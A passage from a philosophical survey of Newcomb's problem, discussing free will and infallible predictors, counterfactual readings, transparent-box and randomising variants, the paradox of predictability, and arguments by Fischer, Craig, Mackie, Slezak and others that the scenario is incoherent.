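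Fischer replied that a person can *make* a choice without *having* a choice. Having a choice requires alternatives, but making one requires only weighing reasons and settling on something. He thought he could still ask which door it would be rational to choose, even if only one choice was possible for him.

The comparison with doors is slightly misleading, because a person can choose the sealed door, push it and fail, whereas she can't even choose an act that an infallible predictor of choices hasn't predicted. Fischer's reply still works if deliberation produces the choice. If she stopped thinking because the outcome was settled, she would be assuming that it was settled whatever she thought, which the predictor's infallibility doesn't imply. So "as if" may concede too much. She can still believe that her reasons determine what she does, even though she has to give up the belief that both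 acts are open.

### Craig's defence of the free chooser

William Lane Craig, a philosopher of religion, rejects the strong claim about the past. In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, he takes the predictor to be God and argues that the chooser is free to take either one box or two. If she were to choose differently, God would have believed something different. He borrows an argument from another philosopher of religion, Alvin Plantinga:

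1. If she were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would take both.
2. If she were to take both and God had believed it, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.
3. So if she were to take both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty.

A parallel argument shows that if she were to take only one box, it would have been full. Craig concludes that she should take only one box. Nozick had said much the same in 1969 about a predictor who looks into the future, because such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than someone who watches her choose.

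Craig answers the charge of backward causation by saying that the player's act does not cause God's belief. Her act makes a proposition about the future true, which is a semantic link, and God knows all true propositions. It follows from God's knowledge that she *will not* choose otherwise, but not that she *could not*. Craig quotes the philosopher James Cargile, who wrote that the player is free but "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

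George Schlesinger, who thought that an infallible predictor was impossible, based an objection on Nozick's observer who can see into the opaque box. He argued that an observer who always advised what was in the chooser's interest would surely tell her to take both boxes. If one-boxing were right, it would then be against her interest to do what is in her interest. Craig answers that a well-informed friend who saw a full box would simply be glad, because he would know that she was about to one-box. Craig also considers a chooser who sees the $1,000,000 herself. He says that if she took both boxes, the money would turn out to have been a hallucination or in some way unreal, which is an implausible way to keep the forecast correct.

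Craig's semantic link also covers only the step from her choice to God's belief. That belief leads God to put banknotes in a box, and Craig has to say that the banknotes would not have been there if she had chosen otherwise. Some philosophers, including Sobel, have suggested that God apprehends the future directly, without mentally representing it, in which case God's past knowledge may not be a fixed feature of the past like an ordinary belief. But money that was in a box last Tuesday is as fixed as anything in the past. Craig and the fatalist still disagree about whether such things could have depended on her present act, and calling the link "semantic" does not settle this.

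Craig's account also works only if the predictor knows the future directly. Nozick's graduate student from another planet bases the forecast on the state of the chooser's brain, so the truth about what the chooser later does does not explain the forecast. If the student could not err, Craig could still say that the forecast would have been different had the chooser chosen differently, but he would need another reason.

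### One full box, two readings

Craig's argument relies on backtracking counterfactuals, which are sometimes plainly acceptable. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who insists on eight hours' sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at 8 a.m. If he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10.

Suppose the opaque box is full and the chooser takes only that box, leaving with $1,000,000. What would she have received if she had taken both boxes?

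| | Standard reading | Backtracking reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept the same** | The full box | The match between forecast and act |
| **Allowed to change** | Whether the forecast was right | What the predictor forecast |
| **Result of two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **So one-boxing** | Cost her $1,000 | Gained her $999,000 |

David Lewis, a leading defender of two-boxing, held that when people imagine a different act, they normally keep the past as nearly the same as possible, and that Newcomb's problem calls for this reading. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 for the backtracking reading. He thought that the chooser should ignore worlds in which the forecast is wrong, because she is practically certain that it is right, whatever she believes about her own choice. On his view, the world to consider in the example is one in which she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

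Ellery Eells replied that this was circular, because Horgan could exclude the worlds with mistaken forecasts only if he had already adopted the backtracking reading. Horgan answered that his certainty came from the predictor's record alone and did not depend on any counterfactual. He later conceded that the dispute was a "hopeless stalemate", since a two-boxer can consistently insist on the standard reading and refuse to justify it in other terms. Craig thinks he conceded too much, and cites Horgan's variation in which taking both boxes leads to the chooser's death. This raises the stakes but doesn't break the deadlock, because a two-boxer can reply that the chooser's fate was already settled and that refusing the extra $1,000 would not have saved her.

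*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to break the deadlock with a principle about aims. An aim such as "to get more than I would if I took one box" can justify an act only if it leads to an aim that the agent can state without "would". For example, someone who wants to earn more than a rival would have earned, and thinks the rival would have earned $1,000,000, can aim to earn more than $1,000,000. The committed two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty, so his corresponding aim is to get more than $0. But he accepts that he will get more than $0 if he takes one box, so this aim gives him no reason to take both.

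The principle has an implausible consequence for Nozick's man with two possible fathers, in the version where the gene shows itself only in his final decision. He must accept that he will probably live longer if he plays baseball. He chooses graduate school because he would be happier there whoever his father is. That reason depends on "would" as much as the two-boxer's does, so the principle would reject it too, but it still looks like a good reason.

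With an infallible predictor, the two readings give the same answer about the full box. No possible world contains both that full box and two-boxing, so the standard reading can't hold the box's contents fixed while supposing that she takes both. As Craig points out, she gets $1,000 in every remaining world where she takes both boxes. But this establishes only what would have happened if she had taken both. Fischer's approach starts from the further question of whether she *could* have taken both.

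### Fischer's route around the counterfactuals

Fischer thinks he can settle the inerrant case without deciding between Lewis and Horgan. He assumes that an agent can perform only acts that extend the actual past. An act extends the actual past if some possible world contains everything that has happened so far, followed by that act. He calls such worlds accessible to the agent, and he thinks she should consider only reasons found in accessible worlds when she deliberates.

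Even with an inerrant predictor, if the box is full, it is full in every accessible world, and if it is empty, it is empty in every accessible world. Either way, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. This is the dominance argument, except that it now compares the actions available to her, without any claim about what would have happened.

Erik Carlson objected in 1998 that Fischer could not stay neutral about the counterfactuals. If the backtracking reading is correct, the opaque box would have been empty if the chooser had taken both boxes. She can take both, and that is all she has to do to make a world with an empty box actual, so surely such a world is accessible to her. But the actual box is full, and Fischer says that she has access only to worlds with a full box. Carlson thought that Fischer could escape only by making the set of accessible worlds depend on what she chooses, which seemed very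 implausible.

Fischer answered in *Newcomb's Problem: A Reply to Carlson* (2001) with an example in which a traumatic event in his youth leaves him unable to choose to pick up a snake. If he were to pick one up, that would show that the event had never happened, but it doesn't follow that he can reach a world in which it never happened. Similarly, John F. Kennedy's assassination is in the past of every world that anyone can now bring about. Fischer said that the world that *would* be actual if someone acted differently need not be one they *can* reach. The first is the world most like ours in which they act differently, while the worlds they can reach are those that share our past.

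The snake example is weaker than it looks, because Carlson's principle concerns options that the agent has, and the frightened man does not have the option of picking up the snake. Fischer grants that the chooser facing an inerrant predictor does have the option of taking both boxes. His distinction between the closest worlds and the accessible ones is a better answer, and it does remove the contradiction, but it leaves him with awkward advice. If the backtracking reading is correct, a chooser with a full box can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, but if she did take both, she would get $1,000. Fischer tells her to decide by the first figure. A one-boxer will ask why the chooser should care about an outcome that she can get but would not get. Fischer has shown that the argument for two-boxing does not need the standard reading, but not that a defender of backtracking must accept that argument.

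Fischer's argument for two-boxing fails if the predictor is infallible. The agent can only one-box if the opaque box is full and can only two-box if it is empty, so she never has two possible acts to compare. Fischer recommends one-boxing in this case because the agent does not know which act is possible for her, there is no dominance argument against one-boxing, and she is far better off in a world where she one-boxes.

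Sobel objected that on Fischer's own principles, whatever a chooser does is rational by default, because it is the only thing she can do. Fischer answered that the rational act is the best among those that her knowledge does not rule out. This changes the test from what she can do to what she can do for all she knows. It also makes his advice about the inerrant case harder to defend, because a chooser who knows that the predictor is inerrant knows that she will not get $1,001,000, even though she could. Fischer can say that dominance settles that case before her knowledge matters, but he then needs to explain why dominance has priority.

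### From 0.9999 to 1

On Fischer's view, the right choice changes when error becomes impossible. *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) reports that many people would similarly take one box if they were sure the predictor would never be wrong, but both if there were the slightest chance of a mistake.

The expected-utility argument gives no support to such a switch:

| Accuracy (R) | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) |
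|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | $920,000 | $81,000 |
| 0.9999 | $999,900 | $1,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last 0.0001 of accuracy changes each value by $100. Leslie would one-box at every accuracy shown here. He imagines a computer that copies his choices and asks whether it would make sense to disregard the copying just because irregular voltage made it fail 8% of the time. Lewis would two-box, taking the extra $1,000 "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to treat a predictor that is certain to be right as a special case, and attributes the temptation to do so to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

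The case for switching to one-boxing when the predictor is infallible is that possibility does not come in degrees. At R = 0.9999, one two-boxer in 10,000 leaves with $1,001,000, so a chooser can suppose that she might too. If the predictor is infallible, no two-boxer can leave with that amount, and the dominance argument compares a possible outcome with an impossible one. This difference arises because error is impossible, not because R reaches 1. An inerrant predictor also has R = 1, but both acts can still be open to the chooser. Ahmed's argument concerns a predictor that is certain to be right, so his conclusion is compatible with a switch at the point where error becomes impossible.

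A practical drawback of Fischer's switch is that the chooser could not tell from any number of correct forecasts whether the predictor was inerrant or infallible, since either kind would always be right. She would need some other reason to think that error was impossible, such as a proof from the laws of nature or a belief about God.

Perfect accuracy does make a minor difference, because it removes the ambiguity Levi identified in success rates. Craig notes that Levi accepted one-boxing when the predictor is never wrong.

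The same worry about abruptness arises for freedom. *Another refutation of compatibilism* (2012), a blog post by a hard determinist (someone who accepts determinism and denies free will), asks why choice should be possible when prediction is almost complete but impossible when it is complete, and takes this as a reason to doubt that anybody ever really chooses. But one could equally well reason in reverse that if people can choose when the forecast is 99.99% accurate, and the last step seems too small to matter, perhaps they can still choose when it is perfect. The answer depends on which kind of freedom is at stake. Openness given the past can disappear all at once, because a single possible exception to the forecast is enough to preserve it. Control by the agent's own deliberation need not change, since she may reason in the same way whether the predictor is perfect or almost perfect.

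## Agents who try to make the prediction fail

Many people think they could prove any forecast of their behaviour wrong by hearing it and then doing something else. If freedom is this power, an infallible predictor and a free chooser cannot both exist. In the standard problem, though, the chooser has little chance to use the power because she does not know the forecast. If she were told the forecast, her power to prove it wrong would contradict the predictor's infallibility.

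### When the chooser can see the forecast

Suppose the opaque box has a window, and the chooser looks through it before she decides. She then knows the forecast, because the box is full if the predictor forecast one-boxing and empty if it forecast two-boxing. She can let her choice depend on what she sees, which gives her four policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* uses "conformist" for someone who does what was forecast and "rebel" or "contrarian" for someone who does the opposite.

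| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Which forecast is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one box** | One-boxes: $1,000,000 | One-boxes: $0 | One-boxing |
| **Always two boxes** | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | Two-boxes: $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| **Conformist** | One-boxes: $1,000,000 | Two-boxes: $1,000 | Either |
| **Contrarian** | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | One-boxes: $0 | Neither |

If the predictor forecasts that the contrarian will one-box, it fills the box, she sees the money and she takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes only that one. Knowing her perfectly does not help the predictor, because neither forecast would be correct. The conformist does whatever the predictor forecasts, so it is always right about her. Even a forecast chosen by coin toss would be correct, though the toss would make a $999,000 difference to her winnings.

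Neal concludes that the version with transparent boxes is not entirely coherent, and notes that the prediction now affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem. Supporters of EDT and CDT mostly agree that the chooser should take both boxes here, since her choice gives her no new evidence about contents she can already see. Anyone who reliably follows that advice is easy to predict, and so finds the million-dollar box empty.

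A predictor can avoid the contradiction by predicting only what the chooser would do *on seeing the box full*, and filling it only if she would then take it alone. There is a correct prediction for every chooser, including the contrarian. She would take both boxes if she saw it full, so the predictor leaves it empty, and she then takes it alone and gets nothing. If the predictor instead predicted what she would do on seeing the box empty, it would fill the box because she would take an empty one alone. She would then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Either way, the prediction is correct, even though she does the opposite of what the contents suggest.

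### The paradox of predictability

A machine can also be a contrarian. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes one that flashes a red light when given the forecast "green" and a green light when given the forecast "red". Anyone who can write a simple computer program could make one, and it doesn't rely on chance. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. In a deterministic world, this intelligence should be able to predict everything, yet it cannot give the machine a correct forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven raised the puzzle in 1965 as a limit on predicting human behaviour, and philosophers now call it the paradox of predictability.

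Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, treats the paradox as a proof rather than a real paradox. It proves that a perfect forecaster cannot interact with a working machine that does the opposite of what is forecast, if the forecaster has to feed its forecast to the machine. He compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Such a program could be used to build another that stopped when the verdict on it was "never stops" and ran forever when the verdict was "stops".

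So if the two do meet, either the forecast is wrong or the machine breaks down. Ismael likens this to stories in which a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather but slips on a banana peel. Craig similarly stops a contrarian from succeeding, by suggesting that a two-boxer who saw the $1,000,000 must have been hallucinating.

None of this conflicts with determinism. In 2010, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers explained why by distinguishing a predictor outside a system from one embedded in it. Let P be the colour that an embedded forecaster feeds into the machine, and A the colour that the machine flashes. The past may fix both: perhaps P is red and A is green. An observer outside that world, who sends nothing into it, can work this out and correctly predict green. The embedded forecaster has a harder task, because its forecast is one of the causes of the flash:

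The machine ensures that A = the opposite of P.

A correct forecast requires that A = P.

No colour satisfies both conditions. The outside observer also needs a forecast that equals A, but A does not depend on that forecast, so a correct one always exists. A conformist machine would ensure that A = P, so any P would be correct.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, later had doubts about the outside observer, because it is unclear what powers something outside the universe could have. The explanation doesn't need such an observer. As Rummens notes, an embedded forecaster can hold the right answer in memory, and the answer becomes false only if it is revealed. The forecaster's ignorance doesn't explain the failure either. Dorst points out that somebody could build the machine to tolerate small measurement errors, for instance by making it flash green whenever a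 lever is anywhere within a certain range. Influences from far away can always arrive between the forecast and the event, which gives Ismael a separate reason to think that nothing inside the universe could know as much as Laplace's intelligence. But a forecaster that overcame this limit would still have to reveal its forecast to the machine.

A revealed forecast can also cause trouble for someone who isn't trying to defy it. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) imagines that Eve's friend Clive asks her for a loan of $1,000. The forecaster Cassandra warns Eve that he won't repay it, but predicts that she will lend him the money anyway. Eve's rule is to follow any expert who has been right at least 80% of the time, and otherwise to follow her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses the loan, Cassandra's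 record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so Eve should have followed her heart and lent the money. If she makes the loan, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, so she should have heeded the warning and refused. Gaifman's solution is for Eve to leave the forecast of her own choice out of her reasoning, since she cannot use Cassandra's reliability as a guide while treating her own decision as a test of it.

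### Why the standard predictor hides its forecast

When the window is covered, the chooser cannot see the forecast, so her choice can no longer depend on it. Unless she leaves the choice to chance, she can only follow a policy of always taking one box or always taking both, and each policy has exactly one correct forecast. A contrarian may take both boxes because she guesses that the predictor expects her to take only one, but the predictor could have foreseen that guess and her response to it.

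The forecast has to be kept completely secret from her. She must not lift the box, because a million dollars in $100 notes weighs about 10 kilograms, and she must not be able to calculate the forecast herself. In Scriven's version of the paradox, nobody tells the contrarian the forecast, but it has the same information as the forecaster, so it repeats the calculation and does the opposite of what was predicted.

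People can sometimes do this without much calculation. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show on which the oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story is meant to make two-boxing look foolish, but Neal objects that she had just heard her classmates scoff at a one-boxer, so she could have deduced the forecast and known before choosing that the opaque box was empty.

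Hiding the forecast removes the contradiction without taking any ability away from the chooser, who may still be disposed to defy any forecast she was shown. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether a person could make it her policy to act against every revealed prediction, and thinks most people would say that she could and that nothing would stop her. The standard problem is consistent with that answer, because the chooser doesn't see the forecast before she chooses and so can't act on the policy.

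But this ability probably does not amount to freedom. The machine with two lights has it, and nobody thinks the machine is free. The honest person with the lost wallet is no less free if she hears her friends' forecast and then does what they predicted. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any implications for the nature of determinism, disagreeing with writers who have used it to defend compatibilism. That denial seems right for the mere ability to do the opposite of what was predicted.

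Rummens and Cuypers used the paradox more modestly. They thought that people can accept or reject a forecast depending on what else they learn, for example by defying it if they discover that the forecaster is trying to manipulate them. Rummens now calls this "counterpredictive control". It is closer to the compatibilist's idea of freedom than the contrarian's automatic defiance is, because the person's reasons decide whether she goes along with the forecast. Someone choosing in front of a closed box doesn't know the forecast, so she has no opportunity to use this control, but that is no evidence that she lacks it.

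### Leaving the choice to chance

She can also try to make the forecast fail by letting a coin toss decide what she does, even if she does not know the forecast. If the coin is fair and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land, no forecast of her act has better than an even chance of being right.

Nozick's rule penalises randomising by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. If such a person one-boxes with probability p, her expected payoff is p × $0 + (1 − p) × $1,000. With a fair coin that is $500, less than the $1,000 a two-boxer gets. The rule is also abrupt, since someone who is certain to one-box gets $1,000,000, while someone who leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of two-boxing can expect $1. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking about the problem.

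An example of Neal's shows that allowing people to randomise creates a different difficulty. Half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Out of every 50 one-boxers, 40 come from the first group and find a full box. Out of every 50 two-boxers, 40 come from the second group and find an empty one, so R is 0.8 for both choices. But a player who has settled on 0.8 and knows how the predictor works can infer that her box is full. For her, the forecast is certain to be right if she one-boxes and certain to be wrong if she two-boxes.

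The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a rule without these drawbacks in a blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. If the predictor expects her to one-box with probability p, it fills the opaque box with the same probability p. Her choice and the contents then behave like two separate tosses of the same biased coin. For p = 0.7, the possible results contribute to her expected payoff as follows:

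| | Box full (0.7) | Box empty (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing (0.7)** | 0.49 × $1,000,000 = $490,000 | 0.21 × $0 = $0 |
| **Two-boxing (0.3)** | 0.21 × $1,001,000 = $210,210 | 0.09 × $1,000 = $90 |

The total is $700,300. For any p, the sum is:

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)²

The box is full with probability p whatever she does, and she takes the clear box with probability 1 − p whatever it holds. The sum therefore reduces to:

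1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Each extra percentage point of p is worth $9,990, so the payoff is highest at p = 1, where she is certain to one-box. A follower of CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so for her each extra percentage point only costs $10. She therefore prefers p = 0, so the original dispute remains and randomising has not helped either side.

Randomizing still ruins the predictor's record. Under Aaronson's rule, the contents match the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and only 0.5 for a fair coin. Anyone with a coin can make forecasts fail in this way, but only by leaving part of the decision to the coin, which is a reason not to equate the power to do this with freedom. Gaifman says that a person who tosses a coin has already chosen to toss it, and that the rest is only carrying out that choice. On that view, a predictor who knows p has predicted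 everything she chose. Aaronson says that quantum chance in the brain would not remove the problem, because the predictor needs only the probabilities, although physics might prevent it from learning enough about the brain to calculate them.

### Twenty thousand correct forecasts

Leslie imagines a chooser who tries to choose randomly and fails. The chooser has faced the boxes 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and "often as randomly as I could". Each time, he finds a note in the opaque box from a Professor Laplace, who has correctly predicted his choice.

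Luck cannot explain this, because if even 100 of those choices had been as unpredictable as a fair coin, the odds against forecasting all of them correctly would be about 10³⁰ to 1. So either the choices were not random, or the professor did not make his forecasts in advance. One reader of Aaronson's post preferred the second kind of explanation, that the predictor can change the boxes' contents after the choice. That explanation would be hard to dismiss if the chooser had used a physical device whose results, according to the best available physics, are not determined by anything in the past. A perfect record against such a device would be evidence against both the physics and the claim that nobody touches the boxes.

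Leslie's chooser relies on his own impulses, which are much easier to predict. People who try to choose at random in their heads often follow some procedure. Neal suggests adding up the digits of a phone number and one-boxing if the sum is even, and Aaronson imagines counting the letters in names from a childhood summer camp. The result surprises the person doing the calculation, but it follows from facts already in her memory.

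Leslie thinks that the professor might succeed with the computer that copies his choices if it ran faster than he does and the world were fully deterministic, but admits that this would be extraordinarily hard. Trivial things in the professor's surroundings could tip a last-moment impulse, so he would have to model those too. Examining his brain in enough detail would seemingly mean destroying it with X-rays, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know both where its particles are and how they are moving. Chaos would make this harder still, since even a spectator's gravitational pull soon alters the paths of billiard balls on a frictionless table.

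Even so, this record, like shorter unbroken ones, would not prove that the predictor cannot err or that the world is deterministic. It is evidence only about the processes that lead to one person's choices. Viger and colleagues argue that a success rate that isn't due to chance rules out some ideas of free will, in particular the idea that a decision is completely independent of every earlier event. Leslie's chooser has better evidence against that idea than most people, because he tried to make his decisions independent and failed.

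The failure does not trouble Leslie, who has never thought freedom and determinism incompatible. He would be glad to learn that no quantum randomness interfered with his decisions, because such randomness would make him partly a puppet of chance. His record is also a poor test of the freedom that compatibilists care about. When he tried to choose at random, he was trying to keep his reasons from determining his choice. The professor's success shows that something in him or his surroundings determined it anyway, but not that his reasons have no control when he doesn't try to exclude them.

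## Mackie's argument that the situation cannot occur

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, thought that knowing how a predictor achieved a record like the professor's would settle what the player should do. In his version, a "seer" has correctly predicted the choice of everybody who has played so far. Mackie went through the ways the seer could have done this and considered what the player could still decide in each case. He concluded that no explanation fits the whole story.

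### Ways the predictor might succeed

In the intended story, the player has a real choice when she faces the boxes, her choice has no effect on what is in them, and the seer's record gives her good reason to expect another correct forecast. Each explanation in the table conflicts with part of this story.

| How the seer succeeds | What is open to the player now | What she should do | What the story loses |
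|---|---|---|---|
| **Trickery:** a trapdoor removes the money if she reaches for both boxes | Both acts | One-box | Settled contents |
| **Backward causation** | Both acts | One-box | A choice without influence on the box |
| **Learning from her earlier rounds** | Both acts | One-box, to improve later forecasts | A choice without influence on any forecast |
| **Hypnosis:** he makes her act match the box | Only the act he has implanted | Two-box, if only she could | A real choice |
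| **Infallible psychology** | Only the act that her character fixes | Advice is pointless | A real choice |
| **Infallible psychology, with warning** | Nothing now, but earlier she could shape her character | Become a one-boxer in advance | A choice that comes after the forecast |
| **Psychology that she can fool** | Both acts | Seem to be a one-boxer, then two-box | A reliable seer |
| **Luck** | Both acts | Two-box | A reason to trust the next forecast |

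If there is trickery, backward causation or learning, the player's act affects how much money she gets, so the dominance principle does not apply and nobody disputes what she should do. Mackie pictured backward causation as a line from the choice back to the forecast and then forward to the money. Leslie agrees that there would be no paradox if the player knew that backward causation was occurring. In the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the choice counts as a cause anyway, because causes are just means to ends and one-boxing is a means to a full box. But two-boxers deny that one-boxing gets anybody a full box, and using the word "cause" more broadly does not answer that objection.

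The hypnotist puts the money in the box or leaves it out, and then makes the player choose accordingly. Mackie treats infallible psychology in much the same way. If the player's character has already fixed what she will do, a strategist's recommendation cannot decide it.

But hypnosis bypasses the player's reasoning, whereas her character may determine her choice through that reasoning, much as Nozick thought causes might "go through" reasons. A compatibilist would then say that she has a real decision to make and that the case still has everything the problem describes. To exclude this case, Mackie needs "free" to mean that the past leaves more than one choice open.

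A player who hears about the game early enough may be able to change the character that the seer will examine. Simon Burgess later built a solution on this idea, recommending that players commit to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered its information. He thought that two-boxing is the right choice after that, but that nearly all the money has already been won or lost by then. Mackie added that the best character would be one that fooled the seer. A player with this character would intend to take one box and change her mind at the last minute, and in repeated games she would seem to have reformed each time. A seer who was often fooled this way would soon lose his record of successful predictions.

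### A character that inclines without fixing

The cases closest to Nozick's are those where the seer's method works very well but not always. A few players may act out of character or break free of the hypnosis. Mackie says two-boxing is then the reasonable choice, but much harder to make when the money is in the box. With a predictor that is 90% accurate and equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers, only one in ten players with a full box takes both, compared with nine in ten of those with an empty one.

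This case seems to have everything the problem requires. The player has a choice, even if her character inclines her one way, her act does not affect the box, and the seer is very likely to be right about her. Mackie can deny that the case is paradoxical only because he holds that causal dependence matters here and probabilistic dependence does not, which a follower of EDT rejects. Viger and colleagues also trace the choice and the forecast to a common psychological cause, and they recommend one-boxing. Mackie has therefore shown that someone who already accepts the causal view will not find the case puzzling, but not that a predictor who is usually right is impossible.

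His method also supposes that the player knows which explanation is true. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, cites a paper by McKay, who argued that a record this good should make the player doubt that her choice has no influence, and perhaps suspect clever cheating. A little doubt is enough to change the advice. Let q be her probability that her act does control the contents, so that one-boxing gets her $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets her $1,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. One-boxing then has the better expected effects if:

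q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

This is true whenever q is above 0.001, so even a follower of CDT should take one box if she thinks the chance of a trapdoor or something like it is more than 1 in 1,000. Mackie had cut the large prize to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. With his prize, q has to be above 0.1, so a follower of CDT can be much more suspicious and still take both boxes.

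Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as intended, "is of a kind that simply cannot occur". The blogger thiagovscoelho agrees and adds an argument about knowledge. Before she knows what she will do, the chooser is supposed to know that her act will match the forecast, and only some mechanism connecting the two could justify this belief. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has nothing to decide. If her deliberation still makes a difference, he argues, she can no longer know in advance that the two will match. But a student can be confident, before working out a sum, that her answer will match the one in the back of the book, even though her own working will produce it.

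### Whether anyone can understand the description

According to Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, the problem breaks down before anybody asks how the predictor works. They try to write down the circumstances in which the chooser chooses:

1. Suppose she faces the boxes with no belief that the contents depend on a prediction. She has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, so she should obviously take both. This is not yet Newcomb's problem.
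2. So she must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. But how many she will take in which circumstances?
3. They cannot be the circumstances in step 1. The answer there is obviously two, so she would conclude that the predictor had forecast two and left the opaque box empty. Taking both would again be obvious.
4. So they must be circumstances in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. This brings back the phrase "how many boxes she will take", and with it the question in step 2.
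5. Every answer contains the phrase again, so a full description would be infinitely long. Nobody can understand such a description, so nobody understands the problem.

If this is right, the predictor's accuracy, its method and the amounts of money in the boxes make no difference. Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet only once. The regress need not arise when they meet repeatedly, because a player can then cooperate at first and afterwards copy the other's last move, without any belief about what the other will do.

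One way out is to drop the prediction and give the chooser only the probabilities, so that a full box is likely if she takes one box and unlikely if she takes both. Maitzen and Wilson answer that the regress returns, because of how conditional probability is defined:

P(full | one-boxing) = P(full and one-boxing) ÷ P(one-boxing)

The probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined if P(one-boxing) is zero. They say that a rational chooser will give one-boxing a probability of zero unless she already accepts that a full box is likely given one-boxing, but that she cannot accept this unless she gives one-boxing a probability above zero. These two beliefs depend on each other, but she can hold both at once. She also has no reason to start from zero, since she has not ruled out either act before weighing the arguments.

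The original regress fails because people can refer to a situation without listing every belief they hold in it. A regular at a café may know that the waiter has already guessed her order, and that he allowed for her knowing this. His guess is about the order she will give this morning, and both can understand which order that is without an infinite description. The phrase "those circumstances" is enough to identify the act that the forecast is about, although Maitzen and Wilson reject it as an answer to the question in step 2.

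Slezak thinks that they noticed something real and misread it. They compare the problem to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one view only seems to mean something. He replies that the liar sentence causes trouble precisely because people understand it. Newcomb's problem, he argues, is a cognitive illusion with the same hidden self-reference, in which the predictor is a mirror and the chooser is playing against herself. He reduces it to two statements:

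(a) I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.

(b) The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.

Together they give "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which is impossible. Slezak concludes that there is no right choice and that the contest between EDT and CDT is misconceived. He draws on Richard Jeffrey, who eventually denied that this was a genuine decision and compared such problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, where someone who keeps climbing returns to the start.

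Statement (a) describes the contrarian who looks into the opaque box before choosing. It is not true of people in the standard problem, because a two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the forecast, and a one-boxer hopes to do what the predictor expected. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the chooser takes both boxes, (b) is true and (a) is false, so there is no contradiction.

Slezak also thinks it is a mistake to look for any plausible mechanism behind the predictor's success, yet he describes one himself. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use it to fill the opaque box or leave it empty in the meantime. He says the subject would face exactly the same choice problem, and if so, the problem can occur. But even if the electrodes could tell the two choices apart, the subject's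 own thinking would have produced the activity that determines whether the box is filled. Her deliberation would then influence the contents, as it does when she shapes her character in advance, and two-boxers would have no reason to object to one-boxing.

### A predictor made of smaller particles

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, set out to show that the game is physically possible, even with an infallible predictor. He imagines a deterministic world that obeys classical physics and contains "dwarfs", whose bodies consist of particles far smaller than any in ours. The dwarfs can measure our particles accurately enough to calculate what a person will do over the next 24 hours. They write either the large prize or nothing on a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, and put it in the second box. The box can stay open, because the player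 learns nothing by looking inside.

Schmidt deliberately has the dwarfs make their forecast 24 hours before the player's time runs out. They can push our particles only very slightly, so nothing they do has a visible effect for at least 24 hours and one minute. If they tried to tell the player the forecast, the message would arrive at least a minute too late for her to defy it. The delay also rules out loops in which an event prevents its own cause, because any influence the player has on the past reaches back at most 24 hours, and its effects take longer than that to become visible.

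Once the dwarfs have made the forecast, only one act can follow, so the choice is not open given the past. The dwarfs tell the player that advice after that point would be futile. But she still has a minute to weigh the two acts, and her decision results from that deliberation, which the dwarfs had to calculate in order to predict her. She is therefore free in the compatibilist's sense. Her situation is the case of infallible psychology, except that the prediction is based on particles instead of character. A compatibilist can accept it as a genuine Newcomb problem, but someone who thinks a free choice must be open given the past cannot.

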